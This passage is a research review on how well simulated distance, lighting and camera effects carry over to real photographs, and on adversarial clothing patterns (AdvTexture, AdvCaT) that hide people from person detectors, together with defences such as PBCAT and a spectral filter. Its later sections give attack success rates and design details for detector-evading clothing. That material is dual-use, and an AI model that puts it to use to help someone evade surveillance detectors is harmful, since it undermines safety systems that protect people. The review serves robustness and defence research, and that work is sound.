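A closer camera records more detail, whereas enlarging a stored image fivefold only spreads each pixel over 25 new ones. Distance also changes perspective. If the front of a box is 2 m from a pinhole camera and the back is 3 m away, the front looks 1.5 times as wide as the back. At 10 m and 11 m, it looks only 1.1 times as wide. Enlarging the distant photograph can give the box the right overall size, but it keeps the proportions of a distant box. For a flat sign that faces the camera, only the loss of detail matters.

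Shrinking comes closer to reality because a distant camera does record fewer pixels of the object. It still leaves several differences:

- **Noise.** If software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, random noise that differs from pixel to pixel also falls to a quarter. A real distant photograph has the full noise in every pixel.
- **Blur.** A lens blur 4 pixels wide becomes 1 pixel wide after the same shrinking, so the result is sharper than a photograph from farther away would be.
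- **Haze.** Air scatters light and lowers contrast with distance, and shrinking does not. Over 50 m on a day with 10 km visibility, the loss is only about 2%. In fog with 200 m visibility it is more than 60%.
- **Perspective.** The proportions of a deep object remain those of a near one.

Research on super-resolution, which aims to restore lost detail in images, suggests that these differences matter. *Frequency Separation for Real-World Super-Resolution* (2019) points out that the usual method of shrinking images can drastically alter sensor noise. *Towards Robust Drone Vision in the Wild* (2022) found that models trained on artificially shrunken images did worse on real low-resolution photographs, and *HighRes-net* (2020) describes the same problem in satellite images. Noise and blur probably affect the restoration of fine detail more than they affect object recognition, so a classifier's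 accuracy could drop less.

Simulating the missing effects doesn't always help either. When Woo and Lee added simulated weather while optimising their aerial patches, the patches did not reliably improve.

### The object's share of the frame

Moving the camera back also brings more background into view. *Beyond Resolution* (Meivar, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from the loss of detail. It studies instance retrieval, in which software compares embeddings to find other pictures of the same individual object in a collection.

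The same picture of an object was pasted, without resizing, onto plain grey squares from 256 to 1,536 pixels wide, so the object's pixels were identical in every square. The network DINOv3 then embedded each square, and the embeddings of the smallest and largest had a cosine similarity of only 0.77.

They also rendered 3,021 objects from five distances, with the farthest 3.3 times the nearest. Each search used a picture from one distance to find the same object among pictures from another. They then repeated the searches after cropping every picture tightly around the object. This made the objects the same size in the frame but left the distant ones blurrier.

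| Network | Wrong first result, full pictures | Wrong first result, tight crops |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Swin-L | 16.0% | 1.5% |
| CLIP-L | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| SigLIP 2-L | 20.2% | 11.3% |

At least 80% of the errors disappeared for nine of the twelve networks. Swin-L combines information at several scales, but it still needed the crops. The renderings had no sensor noise or haze, though, and even the farthest objects were roughly 120 pixels wide before resizing. Lost detail would matter more for a road sign that spans 30 pixels.

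Meivar and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 with small LoRA adapters. They shrank each image, placed it on a grey background, and trained the network to match the original model's embedding of the full-size image. On ILIAS, a collection of real photographs with 1,232 query images and about 100 million unrelated images, the share of searches with a correct first result rose from 55.0% to 60.2%.

This is good evidence that training on simulated size can help with real photographs. In a separate test without training, averaging the embeddings of five differently sized copies of the search picture raised the score by 3.2 points. The best combination of five other alterations added only 0.8, so the benefit seems specific to size. A method that needs more computation raised the score much further, to 76.0%. It used a detector to find regions that might contain objects in the top 1,000 results, then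 cropped those regions and repeated the comparison.

ILIAS has boxes around the objects, so the researchers could calculate how much of each picture an object filled. In a typical matching pair, the object's share of the frame was 3.25 times as large in the search picture as in the other. But differences in distance, lens or cropping could have caused this, so the 5.2-point gain can't be attributed to any particular distance.

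### Patches made of larger areas of colour

For a printed attack, losing fine detail can remove the pattern itself. If software halves the width and height of a checkerboard of single black and white pixels by averaging, every block of four pixels becomes the same grey and the pattern disappears. A checkerboard with squares 4 pixels wide keeps its full contrast after the same change, though its squares shrink to 2 pixels wide. Reducing it to an eighth of its original width and height would turn it grey too.

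Shrestha and colleagues calculate how much of a pattern survives from the air:

pattern pixels per image pixel = R × g ÷ s

Each image pixel spans Rg/s pixels of the design in each direction, where R is the number of pixels across the design, s is its printed width and g is the width of ground covered by one image pixel. For a design 256 pixels and 2 m wide, photographed at 5.6 cm per image pixel, this is about 7, so each image pixel blends about 50 pixels of the design. The patch is only 36 pixels wide in the image. Shrestha and colleagues blur the design to match during the optimisation, so the attack can't rely on detail that the camera would lose.

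Bagley and colleagues instead build patches from clusters, which are irregular areas of uniform colour. Their method clusters pixels that are close in both position and colour, then gives every pixel in a cluster the cluster's average colour. It repeats the clustering throughout the optimisation, so both the colours and the boundaries can change. In a cluster of 20 pixels, brightening one original pixel by 20 units brightens the whole cluster by 1 unit.

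The table gives the average precision of YOLOv2, the detector under attack, when software added the patches to photographs of people. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Earlier patch without clusters | 24.97 |
| Patch clustered only after optimisation | 30.64 |
| 4,000 clusters | 22.23 |
| 3,600 clusters | 16.28 |

Clustering a finished patch did not help, so the optimisation has to account for the clusters. The last two patches differ only in the number of clusters, yet their scores are 6 points apart. The patch with 4,000 clusters is less than 3 points better than the earlier one. Without repeated runs for each setting, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from clustering and how much from picking a good patch out of many.

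Clusters can't be very large either, since attacks with fewer than about 1,000 clusters were ineffective. A patch with 4,000 clusters has roughly as much detail as a grid of 63 by 63 squares, so its colours start to blend once it is less than about 63 pixels wide in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 40 cm wide shrinks to that size a little over 6 m from the camera.

For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of their cardboard figures, so they could switch patches without moving anything. They filmed each figure in a laboratory with controlled lighting, from 2 to 9 m away and up to 45 degrees to either side, with a black screen and random noise as controls. For each patch, they took the detector's highest confidence score in each frame and averaged these scores across frames.

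The clustered patches lowered the detector's confidence more than the earlier patch at most distances. All the optimised patches tended to lose their effect as the camera moved back, but some plots showed large spikes that broke the trend. Bagley and colleagues plot the score for each distance without listing the values, so exact scores at 2 m or 9 m are not available. If the clusters work because they stay effective when they appear smaller, their advantage should grow with distance, but the researchers don't report that it did.

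The screen makes the comparison between patches fairer, but unlike a printed patch, it emits light and has no printing errors. The results also apply mainly to YOLOv2. The patches worked moderately well against several other detectors in software, but the researchers left out the physical results for those detectors because those results were not good enough.

### Photographs from measured distances

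No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fine-tuned a classifier or detector on simulated distances and tested its accuracy before and after on ground or aerial photographs taken at measured distances. It is therefore unknown how much of any accuracy gain from simulated distances carries over to real photographs taken at 5, 20 or 100 m.

*Altitude-Adaptive UAV-to-Map Image Matching for Aerial Geo-Localization* (2026) has one of the designs closest to this report's question. It trains a system on map sections the size of the area a drone would see from set altitudes, then tests it on 1,284 real photographs taken from 100 to 650 m. The system locates the drone by matching its photographs to a map, so even a good result would be weak evidence about recognising a car or a person.

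The attack studies have measured distances, but they don't train a more robust model. Their simulations can be poor at long range, as AdvScene's were beyond 3 m. Shrestha and colleagues used the known size of their model vehicles to calculate the altitude from which a real vehicle would look equally large. A 1:24 model photographed from 1 m thus stands in for a real car at 24 m. The model appears the right size in the image, but the light reaching the camera passes through only 1 m of air instead of 24 m.

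Most collections of aerial images don't record the camera's height precisely, so *TDBench* (2025) used a driving simulator to test vision-language models at altitudes from 5 to 150 m. Accuracy generally fell as altitude increased, although large vehicles could also be hard to detect at very low altitudes because they didn't fit in the frame.

Two newer collections do record distance. *MESSI* (2025) contains drone photographs of the same urban area from 30, 50, 70 and 100 m, plus 15 vertical descents from 120 to 10 m, with the camera's position and orientation for every image. *MultiAltitudeSR* (2026) has 10,752 photographs of crops and weeds from seven altitudes between 10 and 70 m. One pixel covers 3.3 mm of ground at 10 m and 19.9 mm at 70 m. Researchers could shrink the 10 m photographs about sixfold, fine-tune a model on them, and compare how much it improves on other shrunken photographs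 and on real ones from 70 m.

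## Simulated light and camera settings, tested with real cameras

Walking around an object changes the light as well as the angle. A mug may be bright with the window behind the photographer, but from the other side it is a dark shape against the glass. The camera then adjusts its exposure, which can add noise or blur. Training on simulated light and camera settings might help models handle these side effects, and a few groups have tested this on photographs.

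### Rendered oranges

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, applied adversarial training to lighting. They wrote a renderer that calculates how every pixel would change if the light changed slightly. For a matt surface and distant lamps, the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel is:

$$I=\rho\sum_{k=1}^{49}U_k\,B_k(n)$$

Here $\rho$ is the colour of the surface and $n$ is the direction it faces. Each $B_k$ is a fixed shading pattern, and $U_k$ is its strength. The patterns range from even light on all sides to fairly small bright and dark areas. Red, green and blue each have their own 49 strengths, so 147 numbers describe the light.

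In a simplified search with two patterns, an object's brightness is $U_1+U_2x$, where $x$ runs from −1 at its left edge to 1 at its right edge. With $U_1=0.6$ and $U_2=0$, the object is evenly bright. Raising $U_2$ to 0.4 darkens the left edge to 0.2 and brightens the right edge to 1.0. If darkening the left side raises the classifier's loss, the program raises $U_2$ a little and checks again. The real search adjusts all 147 numbers at once. Because it can only combine smooth patterns, it can't produce the pixel-by-pixel noise of an ordinary attack.

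The renderer does not simulate shiny reflections or the shadows that one surface casts on another. These omissions matter little for an orange, which is round and fairly matt, but would matter more for a chair or a metal kettle.

Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, including oranges. For two other versions, they added 100 renderings of oranges to the training data, under random lighting for one and adversarial lighting for the other. They drew new random lighting for each pass through the data, and updated the adversarial lighting against the current classifier. Each search for adversarial lighting stopped when it fooled the classifier or reached 30 steps, a limit meant to prevent extreme results such as turning off the lights.

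The real test used 500 photographs of oranges, taken in a laboratory under different patterns of light from a projector. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks for each training method.

| Training data | Accuracy on the photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| Plus 100 renderings, random lighting | 40.4% |
| Plus 100 renderings, adversarial lighting | 65.8% |

All three versions scored about 77% on CIFAR-100's test images. Random lighting accounted for 36 of the 61 points gained on the photographs, and choosing the lighting adversarially added the other 25.

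A hundred renderings is only about 0.2% of the training data, but CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs of oranges, so the renderings increased that category by a fifth. The renderings also showed single oranges on plain backgrounds, so they may have resembled the laboratory photographs more than CIFAR-100's own pictures do. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the new 3D models and backgrounds. Liu and colleagues don't report how the ordinary classifier did on the same oranges under normal light, so it is unclear how many of its errors the lighting caused.

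Testing only oranges is also a problem, because a classifier that predicts "orange" too often would score well. The 77% on ordinary images rules out an extreme bias toward "orange", but photographs of apples or peppers under the same projector would have been a better check.

The comparison between random and adversarial lighting is more informative because both versions had the same number of extra oranges. It suggests that searching for adversarial lighting can help with real photographs of one kind of object in one laboratory. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They do not report accuracy on rendered oranges before and after training, so it is unknown how much of the simulated gain carried over.

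### A screen in a dark room

ImageNet-ES, a dataset from Baek and colleagues, covers many more categories. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with two ceiling lamps on or off. A computer changed the camera's settings between shots. Half of the pictures were for development and half for testing, and together they yielded 202,000 photographs.

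For each test picture and lighting condition, the camera took five photographs with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings. The manual settings combined three levels each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture:

| Setting | Darkest | Middle | Brightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 250 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Shutter speed | 1/1000 s | 1/60 s | 1/4 s |
| Aperture | f/16 | f/9 | f/5 |

Recorded brightness is proportional to ISO × shutter time ÷ f-number². The brightest combination of settings therefore records about 160,000 times (64 × 250 × 10.24) the brightness of the darkest, and many of the photographs are nearly black or nearly white. However, a slow shutter can't cause motion blur and a wide aperture can't put parts of the image out of focus, because the camera is photographing still pictures on a flat screen.

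Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the 1,000 development pictures with different kinds of augmentation. Basic augmentation changed colours and reduced the number of brightness levels. Advanced augmentation added AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment, which passes images through a second network with randomly disturbed parameters. In some versions, they replaced half of the training images with real photographs from the development set, leaving out those too distorted to identify. They tested each version on the original pictures, on ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur, weather and similar effects added in software) and on ImageNet-ES.

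| Fine-tuning | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus basic augmentation | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Plus basic and advanced augmentation | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Plus real photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Plus real photographs and basic augmentation | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Plus real photographs and all augmentation | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

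Training with the full set of digital changes raised accuracy by 6.4 points on simulated damage (ImageNet-C) but lowered it by 0.5 points on real photographs (ImageNet-ES). Training on real photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and 0.8 points on ImageNet-C. Combining the two raised accuracy on both tests but lowered it by 1.8 points on the original pictures.

The real photographs used for training came from the same camera, screen and room as the test photographs, with similar settings. Some of the 6.2 points may come from learning how that screen looks through that camera. A test with another camera would show how much of the gain is more general.

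A second comparison in the same paper seems to contradict the first. Baek and colleagues tested a publicly available ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Its accuracy on ImageNet-ES was 61.4% with manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With automatic exposure, the difference was larger, at 53.3% against 32.2%. On the original pictures, the two networks' accuracies differed by less than 1 percentage point.

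The two results may conflict because the public network learned from a large dataset with these augmentations, whereas the fine-tuning experiment used only five original pictures per category. Baek and colleagues also list a larger training dataset for the public network than for the ordinary one, so augmentation may not account for the whole difference between those networks. The fine-tuning experiment compares the methods more cleanly, but it is a poor test of how much augmentation could achieve with a large dataset.

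Models trained on far more images lost less accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, which fell from 86.3% on the original pictures to 50.2% with manual camera settings. DINOv2-g fell from 94.7% to 79.6%, and OpenCLIP-h from 94.7% to 77.6%.

### How large was the print?

A screen produces its own light, so the lamps have a limited effect on how the picture looks. With automatic exposure, turning them off changed accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*) therefore photographed printed pictures under six lighting conditions for ImageNet-ES Diverse. The 192,000 photographs were much harder to classify. With automatic exposure, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 17.6% and the augmented one 36.2%.

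Those scores may depend on the printing as much as on the light. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 of the same pictures at two sizes and photographed both sizes under five levels of light, with and without zooming in. Most of the small prints were about 2 cm wide, which was their best reconstruction of the original procedure, and the large ones were 13 cm wide. The table compares the ordinary and augmented versions of ResNet-50, and the last row gives their accuracy on the original ImageNet-ES Diverse photographs of the same 20 pictures.

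| Print | Ordinary, automatic exposure | Augmented, automatic exposure | Ordinary, manual settings | Augmented, manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.0% | 64.3% | 14.8% | 33.1% |
| Small, zoomed in | 30.0% | 61.0% | 16.6% | 40.3% |
| Large | 70.0% | 71.0% | 39.8% | 48.3% |
| Large, zoomed in | 71.3% | 71.7% | 41.0% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 11.7% | 26.0% | 10.2% | 21.0% |

With automatic exposure, the augmented network was 44 points ahead on small prints and 1 point ahead on large ones. The light was the same in both cases, so most of its advantage on small prints came from handling poor print quality better.

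Zooming in on a small print gave a photo typically about 840 pixels wide, far more than most classifiers use, but the ordinary network still got only 30% right. Much of the detail had probably been lost in printing, because at this size the printer has only one dot for each pixel of the original picture and usually needs several to mix a colour.

Many of the photographs taken with manual settings are much too dark or too bright. With these settings, the augmented network kept a lead of about 8.5 points even on large prints, which may be a better estimate of how much augmentation helps against bad exposure. But there are only 20 pictures, so each accounts for 5 points, and two could produce most of the difference.

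Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects, scale replicas of a dog, a frog and two cars, under three kinds of light. Across 288 manual settings, the ordinary network averaged 26.7% and the augmented one 42.9%. Photographing real objects avoids the problems of printing and captures real shading on solid shapes, but four objects are too few to estimate the gain reliably.

Their main purpose was to test Lens, another remedy from the 2025 work, which changes the camera's settings and leaves the classifier as it is. Lens takes photographs at several settings and keeps the one the classifier is most confident about. On the original ImageNet-ES Diverse photographs of the 20 pictures, it raised average accuracy over 12 model configurations from 28.4% to 49.0%. On all four new sets of prints, it did slightly worse than automatic exposure, and on the real objects it scored 51.4%, compared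 with 62.5% for automatic exposure. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for the large white page around each picture, leaving the picture too dark, in which case Lens would have been correcting a fault in the test.

### When augmentation helps with ordinary photographs

All the pictures in these tests had known changes in light or camera settings. Taori and colleagues found little or no transfer of robustness from simulated changes to photographs collected without such control. Those photographs differed from ImageNet in many ways at once, including the choice of objects, backgrounds and camera positions.

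For ordinary models, accuracy on the standard test explained nearly all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and about 95% on ObjectNet, which left little for special training to explain. Even large datasets gave only modest effective robustness. Among the more accurate models, the best results from extra data were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the accuracy expected from the standard test, and one network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

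Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, finding that augmentation could help with real changes in texture and fine image detail, though not with others such as geography. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the test on blur, which used 1,000 Flickr photographs found by searching for ImageNet categories together with "blurry". Every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave the lowest error.

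Both results can be right because the blurry photographs had the same kind of fault that the augmentation simulated. If augmentation adds 20 points on blurred photographs but only 5% of a mixed collection is blurred, the overall gain is 1 point. Hard views could similarly be too rare in ObjectNet for viewpoint training to produce more than small gains.

The two groups also measured different things. Some of the improvement on blurry photographs may come from the models being better overall, and that part would not count as effective robustness.

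Augmentation did not help on two other collections, one of clothing photographed at different sizes, angles and zoom levels, and one of shop fronts from different places, years and cameras. Larger models and pretraining on more data did not help with the clothing either. These results are a reason to doubt that training on blur and noise improves recognition from unusual camera positions. They fit AdvScene's finding that blur and noise did little to keep a patch working as the camera moved.

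A simulation may change the right property in the wrong way. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) examines this in a model that estimates a spacecraft's orientation. The model was trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones taken either in a lightbox, which gives soft light, or under a sunlamp, which imitates direct sun. Random brightness changes made the training images brighter overall than either real set, but turned only 2.0% of pixels fully black or white, compared with 2.8% under the sunlamp. The altered images matched neither set well, though they were closer to the lightbox images.

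The same work shows that the gap between synthetic and real results can shrink even if results on real images don't improve. When most of the network stayed fixed, augmentation increased the error on synthetic images by about 8 to 10 degrees in every run, which narrowed the gap.

### Predicting which photographs will fail

*LAION-C* (2025) reports that the older simulated tests have become easier for models trained on web-scale data, and introduces stronger and less familiar distortions. The older tests can still help decide what to photograph. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 44 classifiers, including versions of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, on the photographs from ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES Diverse.

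For each classifier, they made 18 damaged copies of every original picture it labelled correctly, using effects such as blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness and contrast. They then averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label across the copies. The classifier was more likely to mislabel a picture with a low average when someone photographed it again.

The table shows what share of all failures each way of choosing pictures would find under the milder camera settings if there were time to photograph only a fifth of them.

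| Pictures chosen | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest confidence on the original | 58% | 36% |
| Lowest average after geometric and brightness-curve changes | 60% | 37% |
| Lowest average after simulated damage | 67% | 45% |

The ranking depended on the individual picture, not just its category. When Wei and colleagues swapped the averages between pictures of the same category, most of the predictive value disappeared.

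This result is more favourable to simulation than the fine-tuning experiment on ImageNet-ES, but the two measure different things. A picture of a small, faint object may be hard to recognise after almost any damage, whether from software or a camera. Simulated damage can therefore identify the picture as fragile even if training on that damage would not help the classifier recognise photographs of it.

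The predictions also stopped working under the worst conditions. Wei and colleagues called a combination of light and camera settings extreme if average accuracy was below 20%. This included 5 of the 54 combinations for the screen and 86 of the 162 for prints. For the extreme print combinations, they compared pictures that the classifier got wrong with pictures that it got right. The risk predicted from simulated damage was higher for the failed picture in only 51% of pairs, which is about chance.

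## Detectors trained against attacks and tested on people filmed in printed clothing

Unlike bad light or poor camera settings, an adversarial shirt is designed to cause detection errors. Footage of people wearing such clothing provides the most direct evidence of whether training against simulated attacks protects a detector in real capture, because researchers have tested detectors with and without that training on the same frames.

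The clothing is meant to stop a detector from finding the person wearing it. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) introduced AdvTexture, a pattern that repeats across the whole garment so some of it faces the camera from most sides. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) designed AdvCaT, which looks like ordinary camouflage. They optimised it on a 3D model of a clothed person, using expectation over transformation (EOT) with varied camera angles and lighting.

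They also stretched and warped the simulated cloth. On film, the detector Faster R-CNN missed people in the finished clothes in 85.94% of frames, compared with 19.27% for clothes designed without the warping and 0% for clothes with random camouflage. The finished pattern's success rate in simulation was 99.36%, about 13 points higher than on film.

### Small changes to every pixel

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained detectors with the formula that Mądry and colleagues had used for classifiers. A detector's loss penalizes both wrong labels and badly placed boxes. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object, the attack could change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The backbone, the part of the detector that processes the image before other parts predict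 boxes, had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet.

Printed clothing changes part of an image by far more than 4 steps, so this training does not directly cover it. Later tests showed that the training still helped.

### PBCAT and the most sensitive regions

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, added stronger changes to small parts of each object. Their program makes a training image as follows:

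1. For about half of the objects in the image, it chooses a square at random, usually near the middle of the object's box. The side of the square is about 28% of the box's diagonal.
2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and calculates how strongly the loss responds to changes in each.
3. It keeps the 32 most sensitive small squares, where colour values may change by up to 64 steps out of 255.
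4. It adds a faint change of up to 4 steps to every pixel in the image.

In symbols, the training image is

$$x'=x+M\odot\delta_p+\delta_g$$

where $M$ is 1 in the chosen small squares and 0 elsewhere, $\delta_p$ is the strong change and $\delta_g$ is the faint one. For an object whose box is 300 pixels wide and 400 tall, the diagonal is 500 pixels and the square is 141 pixels wide. The square covers a sixth of the box, and the strong changes cover a twelfth. The position is random because a square in a fixed place would give away where the box should be.

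The program updates the changes and the detector's parameters in the same pass, which saves time. Training still took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the earlier method.

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the result by optimising new patterns against each detector and rendering them on a 3D person in front of 130 background photographs. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN, on a scale from 0 to 100.

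| Training | No attack | AdvTexture, adaptive | AdvCaT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Small changes to every pixel | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on strong local patches without the faint changes gave almost no protection against clothing (1.6 and 0.8). Combining the faint changes with ordinary square patches gave 24.9 and 19.5, which is worse than the faint changes alone. PBCAT's advantage over the earlier method therefore depends on choosing the sensitive regions. (In this comparison, the paper gives PBCAT's AdvTexture score as 63.3 instead of 60.2.)

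PBCAT's score against AdvTexture also depended on the exact settings. It fell to 43.7 when the program kept 30% of the small squares instead of half, and to 19.0 when it kept 70%. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they used for their main results, so PBCAT might do less well against a new pattern. Its protection also varied between detectors. On DN-DETR, a transformer, it scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

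The physical test was much smaller, with four videos from the designers of the two patterns, filmed indoors and outdoors. Li, Zhu and colleagues report that the ordinary detector often missed the people and that PBCAT found them in most frames, but they give no rates. The clothing was not designed to fool PBCAT.

### Filmed clothing made for an undefended detector

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, used more of this footage and did publish scores. They took 192 frames for each pattern, 32 from each of six videos of three actors indoors and outdoors. In the AdvTexture recordings, the actors turned slowly in a circle, normally 2 m from the camera. The designers had optimised both patterns against an undefended Faster R-CNN.

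The trained detector in this test was Li, Chen and Hu's, without PBCAT's patches. Zhang, Chang and colleagues also tested a spectral defence, which blurs suspicious areas before the detector processes the image. The table compares AP50 on filmed footage with AP50 in simulation, where they optimised a new pattern for each defence.

| Defence | AdvTexture, filmed | AdvCaT, filmed | AdvTexture, simulated and adaptive | AdvCaT, simulated and adaptive |
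|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 5.94 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial training | 99.01 | 100.00 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Spectral defence | 85.94 | 18.95 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Both | 100.00 | 100.00 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Adversarial training alone raised AP50 from 0.23 to 99.01 for AdvTexture and from 5.94 to 100 for AdvCaT. In the earlier experiments on the two patterns, the undefended Faster R-CNN never missed people wearing clothes with random designs. The training therefore removed nearly all of the effect of these particular adversarial clothes.

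Some of the gain against AdvTexture may come from better-fitting boxes. In simulation, Hu and colleagues found that the pattern succeeded in 99.98% of images when a correct box needed at least 50% overlap with the person, but in only 21.73% when 10% was enough. Faster R-CNN often still drew a box around the person, but the box was much too large. A box twice as wide and twice as tall as the person has only 25% overlap, so AP50 counts the person as missed. AdvCaT succeeded in more than 99% of images at both thresholds, so its filmed result is better evidence that the trained detector finds people whom the ordinary one misses entirely.

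The simulated attacker knew about the training and the makers of the filmed clothes did not, so the difference between 29.08 in simulation and 99.01 on film does not show that real capture weakened the attack. Separating the effect of that knowledge from the effect of filming would require a simulated test of the original pattern on the trained detector. Zhang, Chang and colleagues report simulated tests of the original AdvTexture on the spectral defence with and without training, but the scores of 85.94 and 100.00 are exactly the same as on film, so one pair may be a copy of the other.

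The film also can't show whether the spectral defence improves on adversarial training, because training alone already scored 99 and 100. In simulation, adding the defence raised the AdvTexture score by 41 points.

### How the spectral defence works

The spectral defence looks for areas with unusually strong contrasts. It takes the brightness of four neighbouring pixels, $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, and calculates three differences:

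$$\frac{b+d-a-c}{2},\qquad \frac{c+d-a-b}{2},\qquad \frac{a+d-b-c}{2}$$

These measure contrast horizontally, vertically and diagonally. The program combines the measurements into one number, averages it over neighbouring blocks and blurs the area if the result is above 0.17, on a scale where white is 1. For example, the contrast is 0.6 at the edge of a bold stripe where the left pixels are 0.2 and the right ones 0.8, but only 0.02 in soft shading where they are 0.50 and 0.52. The program repeats the calculation on smaller versions of the image to find coarser patterns.

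An attacker could try to avoid the blurring by using weaker contrasts. Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that a pattern this weak changes each pixel only slightly, which adversarial training covers. However, their proof shows only that small pixel changes produce weak contrasts, and large changes can too. Dyeing a white shirt dark blue, for example, changes every pixel on it a great deal but adds contrast only at the edges. The simulated results still support combining blurring with adversarial training, but the proof doesn't guarantee that together they cover every attack.

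### Clothing made for the trained detector

For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed clothing optimised against defended detectors. Their patterns did not have to repeat or look like camouflage, which gave the optimisation more freedom.

They made four outfits, each a shirt and trousers. They optimised three of them against one detector each: the undefended Faster R-CNN, the version trained on small pixel changes, and a version with FNC, a defence that caps unusually strong signals inside the network. They optimised the fourth against all three detectors together. Two actors wore each outfit and turned in a circle 4 m from the camera. A frame counted as a miss if the detector drew no box around the person with more than 0.5 confidence and more than half overlap. Every published rate is consistent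 with a count out of 128 frames.

| Outfit made for | Undefended, simulated AP50 | Undefended, filmed frames missed | Trained, simulated AP50 | Trained, filmed frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 0.03 | 96.09% | 62.65 | 5.47% |
| FNC detector | 1.94 | 78.12% | 69.12 | 7.81% |
| Trained detector | 4.40 | 67.97% | 5.97 | 76.56% |
| All three | 0.19 | 96.09% | 11.08 | 64.84% |

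Training lowered the share of missed frames from 96.09% to 5.47%, or by 91 points, when both detectors faced the outfit made for the undefended one. This agrees with the 2026 film. But when each detector faced the outfit made for it, training lowered the share from 96.09% to 76.56%, or by 20 points. Both results come from real capture, yet only about a fifth of the benefit remained once the attacker knew about the training.

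The outfit made for the trained detector was less effective against the undefended one, so an attacker who guesses wrong about the defence will have a weaker attack. The outfit made for all three detectors largely avoided this problem, hiding people from the undefended detector in 96.09% of frames and from the trained one in 64.84%. With only one printed outfit of each kind and two actors, the exact rates could easily change in a repeat, but a rise from 5% to 65% or 77% is too large to be explained by which frames were selected.

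The 2025 and 2026 results are comparable only if the trained detectors are similar. Both groups used a trained Faster R-CNN released by Li, Chen and Hu. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give its training limit as 4 steps out of 255, the limit used for COCO. Zhang, Chang and colleagues mention 8 steps in one passage, but this may be a mistake, since Li, Chen and Hu used that limit for another dataset. The simulated scores also suggest that it was the same detector that Li, Zhu and colleagues compared with PBCAT. They reported 30.5 and 39.6 for the two clothing patterns, and the scores in the 2026 test were 29.08 and 39.59.

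The conflicting results are therefore much more likely to come from the choice of clothing than from a difference in training. The films also differed in distance and scoring, but the 2025 study found the same contrast with one detector, the same two actors and one scoring rule.

PBCAT is a different detector, so its miss rate against adaptive clothing could be well below 76.56%. But its scores of 60.2 and 56.4 were against patterns that had to repeat or look like camouflage. In simulation, the detector trained without PBCAT's patches scored 29 to 40 against adaptive versions of those patterns, but only 5.97 against the less constrained design. No published test on film has used clothing designed to fool either PBCAT or the combination of spectral defence and training.

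Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-authored the papers on both clothing patterns, both training methods and both of the larger filmed tests. This helps explain why the studies share so much material and are easy to compare, but it also means they are not independent replications.

### Whether a simulated test is enough

Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests are sufficient because printing errors and changes in lighting usually weaken a physical attack, so a defence that works in simulation should work even better in reality. The 2025 results fit this argument for the detector trained on small pixel changes. With the outfit made to attack it, the detector found the person in 23% of filmed frames, while its simulated AP50 was 5.97. The filmed figure was higher than the simulated one for all four outfits, although the two measures are not the same.

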